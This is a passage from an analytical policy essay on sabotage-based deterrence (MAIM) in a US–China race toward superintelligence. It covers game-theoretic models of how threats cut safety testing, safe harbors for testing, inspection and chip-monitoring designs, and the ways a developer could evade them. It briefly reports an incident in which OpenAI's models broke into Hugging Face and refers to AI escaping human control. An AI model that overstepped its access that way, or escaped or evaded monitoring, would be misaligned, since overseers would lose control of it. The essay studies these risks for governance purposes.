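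A supporter of MAIM can use Root's game to argue that states will sabotage each other anyway, so it's better to have rules. A critic can answer that the way out of mutual sabotage in that game is a shared fear of accidents, which governments could try to build up directly.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) deals more directly with safety work. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for disasters such as an uncontrolled system or a war. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than half, of getting AGI first.

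When the rival is careful, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) but lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. If *c* is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline. If *c* is 30, neither country has a reason to change course alone, whether both are careful or both are accelerating. Once one country accelerates, both lose *c*, so the other can't avoid that loss by being careful.

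In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. When *c* is 10, the net temptation is 6. If there is a 90 percent chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, a baseline country needs to earn only 0.67 more per round than it would by accelerating alone for both countries to stay careful. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to earn 6 more. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is also when a sabotage threat would be most intense.

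The countries in this game cannot attack each other. A threat that punished only acceleration would reduce the temptation to accelerate, while a threat against any project near completion would hurt the slower, more careful country most. Countries in the game can also only be careful or not, with no degrees in between, and the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

Of these studies, only this game clearly lets the players choose how much safety work to do. The published summary of Root's paper describes misalignment as a shared risk but doesn't mention a choice about testing. Burdette and Demelash take a political perspective on AGI and ask when states attack. Delaney counts the time that a slowdown would give alignment researchers, but not the testing that a threatened project would skip. So the estimates most favorable to sabotage threats, and some of the least favorable,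 leave out the way the threats are supposed to backfire.

### Whether the race or the threat is the source of danger

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers the AI race would create anyway, such as poor intelligence about a rival's progress and the temptation to strike early. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They intend their proposals to make this existing hostility more predictable.

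Katzke and Futerman (2024) support the first half of this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would increase the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of the system. If they are right, sabotage threats should be compared with a dangerous race, because a calm world without threats isn't an available alternative.

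But a threat can still add to an existing danger. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the risk of attack also exists already, because military cyber units routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. The disagreement is then about how a declared policy changes the target's beliefs. Clear rules could show a government that already feared sabotage which work was safe, and so calm it, but the same announcement could alarm a government that had hardly thought about sabotage. The second case may be more common at present, as AI developers in both countries have so far behaved as if they worried much more about their rivals' products than about their rivals' missiles.

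Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that threats are useful against a state that refuses to stop. Linking the threat to especially risky methods, above all fully automated AI research, would push that state toward safer ones. The state would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Using safer methods would improve safety, but having less for research might not, because a project short of money and staff could cut its safety teams as easily as any others. They do not consider whether a threatened project would test less.

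### Whether giving up costs as much as being attacked

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a more basic objection to deterrence. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they say that halting development would be "essentially the same" for a state as suffering an attack, since it loses the program in both cases. A state with nothing to gain by stopping might therefore continue and hope that it isn't attacked.

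In the model, a developer that carries on at an attack risk of 0.05 has a 19 percent chance of finishing safely, while one that gives up has no chance. Raising the attack risk lowers the 19 percent but never makes it zero. The threat cannot deter a developer that would lose at least as much by giving up as it would from an attack, so it only makes the developer work faster.

MAIM's supporters can reasonably reply that a state that complied could keep the rest of its AI industry, because the regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is a response to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Giving up the bid would be the better choice if that industry and a future in which no rival dominates were together worth more than 19 percent of the value of superintelligence. But a government would have to believe that the threatener would leave the rest of its industry alone, and would have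 to know what counts as a bid for dominance.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that anyone could know this. They predict that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats the passage in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be.

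The example shows that vague threats can deter an act that a state can easily avoid, such as taking down a power grid, which doesn't happen through gradual product improvements. An AI developer, though, moves toward the point that would trigger sabotage by doing its ordinary work. If it can't tell where that point is, it has to treat every month as dangerous. Keeping the threat vague therefore hinders safety work, even if it takes little effort from the threatener.

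The only clear line proposed is fully automated AI research, and the argument over it depends on how long that stage would last. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. For an even chance of stopping a project within 12 months, a rival needs an attack risk of about 0.06 a month, and for an even chance within two months, it needs about 0.35. In the earlier example, a developer does no safety work once the risk reaches 0.2. If Abecassis is right, a threat to attack only at this stage either fails to stop the project or removes the developer's reason to test it.

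### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney begin with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and both sides understand that enough of the victim's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. For AI sabotage, most of these conditions are absent or doubtful. Nuclear weapons also remain under their owners' control, whereas an AI system might escape control without anyone attacking it.

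Wildeford and Delaney add that the target could deter the saboteur. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that living with American superintelligence was less dangerous than trying to prevent it. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation, protecting its projects and hiding their progress. They call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong agreement on red lines and escalation.

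Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this comparison is irrelevant because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. They are right about that, but China might still be too frightened of American retaliation to attack.

If Wildeford and Delaney are correct, a sabotage threat is unlikely to be carried out but hard for the target to ignore. That is close to the most dangerous combination in the model, where the developer hurries because of an attack that probably won't come. Their doubts about whether MAIM would work therefore also suggest that it would do harm, which is a stronger conclusion than they draw.

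### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would first formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI programs, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. Mazarr thinks this is feasible because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. If so, no single month would decide the contest, and neither side would need to strike in advance.

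He also argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward, because peace then depended on each side knowing it could not disarm the other by striking first.

The backfire argument appears in Mazarr's essay in a summary of his strategy that he asked ChatGPT to write. The summary warned that threats of disruption could make the dangers worse "by encouraging secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability", which Mazarr thought was well put. The essay doesn't apply this point to testing, but his proposal would address the problem, since a believable promise not to attack lowers *h* directly. In the earlier example, removing an attack risk as large as the race pressure more than doubles safety work, even though the race continues.

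Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is that states won't believe such promises. Russia, they write, would take no comfort from an American assurance that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for pledges to solve the problem alone and sees them as a base for further measures. A channel for that kind of bargaining exists, since AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

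A deeper problem is that restraint does nothing to stop a reckless project. If Mazarr is wrong about gradual progress and one state is about to lose control of a superintelligence, a promise not to interfere would be a terrible mistake. No government is likely to keep that promise if it believes its country is about to be destroyed, so in practice the pledge would cover ordinary progress but not settle what happens in an emergency. It could still do a lot of good, because developers would spend most of their time making ordinary progress.

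### Slower development with a higher risk of war

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have made the broadest comparison in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which rates the dangers of four possible futures.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies develop AI under light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
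| The United States races to control AI | High | Low | High | High |
| States threaten to sabotage each other | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| States build the means to halt AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

*Ratings by Barnett and Scher, with the scenarios described in other words.*

Barnett and Scher think the light-regulation scenario is closest to the present. By their ratings, moving from there to mutual sabotage would lower the risk of losing control of AI but raise the risk of war. They rate sabotage as better than an American race for dominance on two risks and no worse on the others. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that threats are preferable to an unrestrained race, though Barnett and Scher consider every option except a halt unacceptably dangerous.

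Barnett and Scher's rating for loss of control assumes that the threat keeps development slow. To make that more likely, they suggest lengthening the time a secret dash would take, for example by dismantling some data centers, much as the naval treaty of 1922 made countries scrap warships. They also ask whether repeated sabotage would keep working, since each attack uses up a method and teaches the target to defend itself. The saboteur might eventually run out of options. If the threat weakened gradually, it would pass through the middle range, where harm is greatest in the model.

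Even a stable standoff would leave reasons to rush. Barnett and Scher point out that the United States and China could each convince the other that it wasn't seeking dominance and still hurry toward superintelligence for the money. They think this would probably be safer than an arms race. But either country could still build a misaligned system, and a rule against seeking dominance wouldn't require the tests that might catch the problem.

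## Threats designed to reward safety work

A government could try to design a sabotage threat that encourages a rival's developers to run safety tests instead of cutting them short. It would promise to leave the project alone while the developers tested their system carefully, and threaten to attack if they skipped the tests. The rival would have to believe both the promise and the threat, and governments are usually much better at making believable threats than believable promises.

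### Why a threat needs a believable promise

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling gave the example of the warning "One more step and I shoot". The warning gives people a choice only if they believe they won't be shot if they stop. Similarly, a state that expects an attack whether or not it tests its AI has no reason to spend extra months testing.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this difficulty the "assurance dilemma". Steps that make a threat more believable, such as positioning forces or recruiting allies, also make it harder to believe that the threatener will hold back if the target complies. From 1987 to 2021, US National Security Strategy documents contained on average 13 times as many threats as promises of restraint. Estimates of how often American threats have worked range from 18 to 31 percent. This low success rate may have other causes, since governments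 often threaten states that are unlikely to give way.

According to Pauly, a target may expect punishment even after complying because the threatener has other demands, because another enemy can also attack, or because the concession reveals something that provokes new demands. In the 1980s, South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up their nuclear program because they expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. China's leaders could reason similarly about AI, since the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips for several reasons and would probably continue even if Chinese developers tested every model for a year.

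Powerful states find it especially hard to reassure others. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this in 2018 on 1,028 Americans. The participants read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands. Some read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

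When China was stronger, participants found its threat more believable but its promise of restraint less believable. The threat gained about twice as much on a five-point scale as the promise lost, so strength still helped China overall. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and it made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist. The participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, but leaders probably look at a rival's record in much the same way. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a record of promising to spare a rival's AI project and then sparing it.

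In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus use a formal model to show that states need assurances only when war would result without them, either because power is shifting or because neither side values the possible compromises enough. Both conditions could apply to AI. Power might shift quickly toward whoever is ahead, and a state that expects the winner to take everything would see little value in a compromise. But the same conditions also make a promise hard to keep. In the model, leaders keep their word because they lose support at home if they break a public promise, and a promise about covert sabotage might never become public.

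### Libya's bargain and how it ended

The Libyan case shows that reassurance can help a threat succeed, and that the promises made can later fail. In 2003 Muammar Qaddafi had a secret nuclear program that used parts from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan, and decades of sanctions had badly damaged Libya's oil industry. That March, Libya began talks with the United States and Britain about its weapons. Qaddafi feared that if he admitted to the program, his enemies would use the admission as an excuse for war.

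Pauly describes how the two governments dealt with this fear. They had already tied different sanctions to different demands. Handing over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing ended the UN sanctions, while the American sanctions depended on the weapons. They hid the talks from Israel, which might have bombed the program, and from American officials who opposed any deal. When they seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya in October 2003, they showed the evidence privately to Qaddafi's intelligence chief instead of announcing it. Qaddafi's son later said that this discretion convinced his father they weren't looking for a pretext. Libya let inspectors in within two weeks and publicly gave up the program on December 19.

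Some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to give up its weapons programs, and the invasion certainly frightened Qaddafi. But a stronger threat nearly wrecked the deal in December 2003. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein, Libya tried to postpone its announcement, and British prime minister Tony Blair spent half an hour on the phone calming Qaddafi down.

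In 2006 Britain signed a pledge not to use force against Libya. Five years later, British and American aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and the rebels killed him. Pauly reads the participants' memoirs as showing that President Obama's advisers hardly mentioned the 2003 bargain. They were trying to prevent a massacre of civilians. A few younger staff members did warn that countries such as Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons.

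A different American government broke the promise, for a reason unrelated to nuclear weapons. A Chinese project that admitted American inspectors would face the same danger, since a crisis over Taiwan could lead the United States to break any promise about AI. But the promise would not have to last as long. Qaddafi gave up his program permanently, whereas a developer that pauses to test keeps its staff, chips and model. It needs its rival to hold back for perhaps a year, and if the promise starts to look doubtful, it can stop testing and finish its project.

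### A threat that eases during testing

In the model used so far, the attack risk was the same during building and testing. If the two differ, only the risk during testing affects how long the developer tests, because building is already over. Let h1 now stand for the monthly attack risk during testing (earlier it meant the risk after completion). The accident risk that the developer accepts is then

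a∗ = h1 / (h1 + k),

whatever the risk was during building. With k = 0.2 and an accident risk of 50 percent before testing, an h1 of 0.005 leads to 15.1 months of safety work, and an h1 of 0.10 leads to 2.

| Attack risk while building | Attack risk while testing | Months of safety work | Accident risk accepted | Chance the project finishes | Total accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 15.1 | 2.4% | 45% | 1.1% |
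| 0.03 | 0.03 | 6.7 | 13% | 40% | 5.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 33% | 40% | 13% |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 33% | 72% | 24% |

*Invented figures. Attack risks are per month, building takes 24 months, a0 = 0.5, k = 0.2 and L = 0.*

Raising the risk of attack during testing from 0.03 to 0.10 stops almost no additional projects. The developer tests for two months instead of nearly seven, so its total risk of attack stays about the same and its chance of finishing stays at 40 percent. The finished system is more dangerous because it gets less testing.

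The pattern in the last row is the worst, and governments would tend to produce it, since a project alarms its rival most when it is nearly finished. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states respond to a determined rival with escalating interventions. If these escalate as the project progresses, the heaviest pressure will fall on the testing.

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects anyone who meets certain conditions. A safe harbor for testing would weaken deterrence somewhat, because it makes the project more likely to succeed. With a sabotage risk of 0.03 throughout, it raises the developer's chance of finishing safely from 35 percent to 44 percent. The threatener could bring that chance back to 35 percent by raising the sabotage risk during building to 0.04, and the total accident risk would then be 0.9 percent instead of 5.2 percent. In the model, a threat can therefore discourage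 a project just as much while doing far less harm to testing.

The benefit of a safe harbor depends on the developer believing the promise. Suppose the developer sees a one in five chance that the safe harbor is a trick and the real attack risk during testing is 0.10. It would then test for about 10.5 months and accept a 6 percent accident risk. If it put the chance of a trick at one in two, it would test for 5.5 months and accept a 17 percent accident risk, which is higher than it would accept under an honest threat with a steady attack risk of 0.03.

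Developers test models during training, and when a test goes badly they often train the model further. A heavy threat during building would therefore eliminate some safety work too, and the two governments would have to agree on when testing had begun.

### Which trigger to choose

A threat also needs a trigger, the act or condition that would bring an attack. The threat favors caution only if the rival can see the trigger and a careful project can avoid it.

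| Trigger | Can a rival see it? | How a developer might cheat | Can a careful project avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability | Only through tests or leaks | Skip the tests or hide the results | No, since careful tests find it sooner |
| The amount of computing | Mostly, from buildings and power use | Use hidden sites or more efficient methods | Only by staying small |
| Automated AI research without human oversight | Hardly at all from outside | Have people approve everything unread | Yes |
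| Refusal of inspection | Yes | Show inspectors only some of the sites | Yes, if it can trust the inspectors |

*The entries are judgments.*

Rivals fear what a project's AI can do, but a capability threshold is a bad trigger for sabotage. If a finding like the one that led OpenAI to pause training in August 2026 could bring an attack, a developer would have good reason not to look for one. The threshold therefore punishes the developer that tests most thoroughly and reports most honestly.

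Computing power is much easier to see, but it is a poor measure of progress. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals would also have to track new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that had needed far less money and equipment than competing American models. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which Washington sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and thinks it is rushing to build superintelligence. A limit on computing power would also discourage safety tests that run thousands of copies of a model, since these need many chips, unless the agreement exempted them.

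A threat against fully automated AI research, the threshold proposed under MAIM, would reward safety work better, because keeping people in charge of the research is itself a safety measure and a careful project can do it. But companies already plan to cross that threshold. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". American laboratories have similar ambitions, so the threat would apply to work that developers regard as normal.

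A satellite can't tell whether anyone in a data center is reading what the AI proposes before approving it. Monitoring is even harder if David Abecassis is right that the fully automated stage could be over in days or weeks. Inspectors who visited every 30 days would have a one in three chance of arriving during a ten-day run, and less if the developer knew their schedule, so they would need to be there all the time or have instruments that run continuously. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if this stage comes too close to superintelligence to be a workable threshold, the same monitoring would let states agree on earlier ones. That is sensible, but it means the monitoring has to exist before the threat can work as intended.

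Threatening sabotage if a state refuses inspection solves part of the problem, because everybody knows when a government has turned inspectors away. Inspectors who got in could look for unsupervised research, which nobody can see from outside. Of these options, this combination gives a careful developer the clearest way to avoid sabotage. It fails if the developer has a secret site. It also assumes that a state refuses inspection because it has something to hide, when it might refuse because it fears an attack.

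### Whether China's leaders fear losing control

A safe harbor is easier to arrange if both governments fear losing control of AI, because each then has its own reason to test and wants the other to test too. The strongest sign that China's leaders share this fear is an essay published on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals people don't expect and could even threaten human survival.

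Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other official statements express similar concern. One, included in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), calls on the international community to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks before the essay appeared, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

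The essay is weaker evidence of what China would do. The warning is one sentence in a long text that gives far more space to poor countries' lack of access to AI, slow and fragmented international rules, and export controls. Jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. The meaning of the key phrase is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

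The essay's proposals also fall far short of inspections. In the version that *Qiushi* republished on November 27, they include safety limits that nobody may cross, systems for risk warnings and emergency response, and human control of AI at all times. But cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay also opposes countries putting their own security above that of others, and Beijing would very probably see an American sabotage threat as an example of this.

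Still, President Trump said on November 20, the day after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen, that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. The public record shows that influential people in China take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't show that they fear it more than falling behind.

### What a safe harbor would need

Inspectors would first have to establish that a project in the safe harbor was really testing. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centers and devices that confirm where chips are. Neither would show what the chips are doing. In conventional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while copies of a finished model under test can run almost independently. A cap on the traffic between groups of chips would therefore stop most conventional training but allow most tests.

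Two newer methods weaken this check. Google's DiLoCo lets developers train a model across distant sites with slow connections. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time running the model so that it can practice, which looks a lot like testing. Inspectors would also need a complete log of the jobs on every chip, and would have to rerun some of them to confirm that the log was accurate. If a developer needed 500 forbidden jobs to train a useful new model, and inspectors reran a random 1 percent of the logged jobs, they would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing all 500. This method can't detect work on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

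They would also have to check that nobody was using the system for weapons research while it was officially being tested. It is harder to judge how good the tests are, since a developer can run easy ones for a year. But a rival would have reason to want good tests, because an accident could harm its own country too.

A safe harbor should protect developers that report faults, because they would keep quiet if an honest report could end their protection. The reaction to OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face gives some idea of how such reports would be received. In a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan treated the incident as proof that the danger was real and argued that AI agents need clear limits and records of what they do. Zhong also blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety. A government can tolerate that kind of criticism,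 and people in China still learned from the incident.

The November essay gives Beijing's side of the same problem. Countries have no common rules for reporting flaws in AI, and in 2026 single faults in widely used open models hurt companies in dozens of countries while information about the faults spread slowly. Sharing fault reports would be a modest first step, because the two governments could do it without opening any data centers. It would also help with what Pauly calls assurance. A state has less to fear from admitting what its rival already knows, and the Libyans admitted more each time the Americans and British showed them evidence they had found.

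The hardest condition would be on the threatening government, which would have to hold back its own project while its rival tested and let the rival confirm that it had. In the model, a developer with a safe harbor and an attack risk of 0.005 tests for 15.1 months if nobody else is racing. If the threatener's own project has a 5 percent chance of finishing first each month, the developer tests for only 4.2 months and accepts a 22 percent accident risk, because safety from attack is of little use if it loses the race while testing.

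The threatener would also have to limit what it did with its lead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States restrain its use of new AI capabilities so that other countries don't expect it to subjugate them. This is one way to build the record of restraint that Cebul and colleagues found persuasive. But a threatener that accepted all these conditions would give up most of what it might have hoped to gain by attacking, and the arrangement would look more like an arms control treaty than a threat.

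### Inspectors who find the targets

Inspection is dangerous for the state that allows it. Someone who checks that a project is testing also learns where its chips are, how they get power and cooling, and how close the system is to completion, which an attacker would also want to know. Arnold adds that watching a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets.

Iraq's experience would worry any government in this position. UN inspectors worked there for most of the 1990s, and Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam Hussein's senior ministers, complained to them that "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The following month, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services.

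Whether inspection still makes a project safer from attack depends on what the inspectors find. In the earlier example of a rival that sees a bunker going up, the rival would lose 100 units from a dangerous project and 30 from attacking. If an attack has an 80 percent chance of success, attacking is worthwhile once the rival puts the chance of danger above 37.5 percent. If what inspectors learn raises the chance of success to 95 percent, that threshold falls to about 32 percent. A project that could show it was harmless, and lower the rival's estimate from 50 percent to 20, would still be much safer after letting the inspectors in. A project that looked more dangerous on inspection would have given its rival a reason to attack and information that would help the attack succeed.

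Governments can reduce this danger by limiting what inspectors learn. The largest data centers are already visible from space, so confirming their locations reveals little. Sealed instruments could report only whether a site had broken the traffic cap, and inspectors from a third country could keep the details confidential. Inspectors would not need to know where the developer kept its backup weights, so even a treacherous rival could not easily destroy the whole project. But a state that can hide a backup from inspectors can also hide a running copy, which is the main thing its rival wants to rule out.
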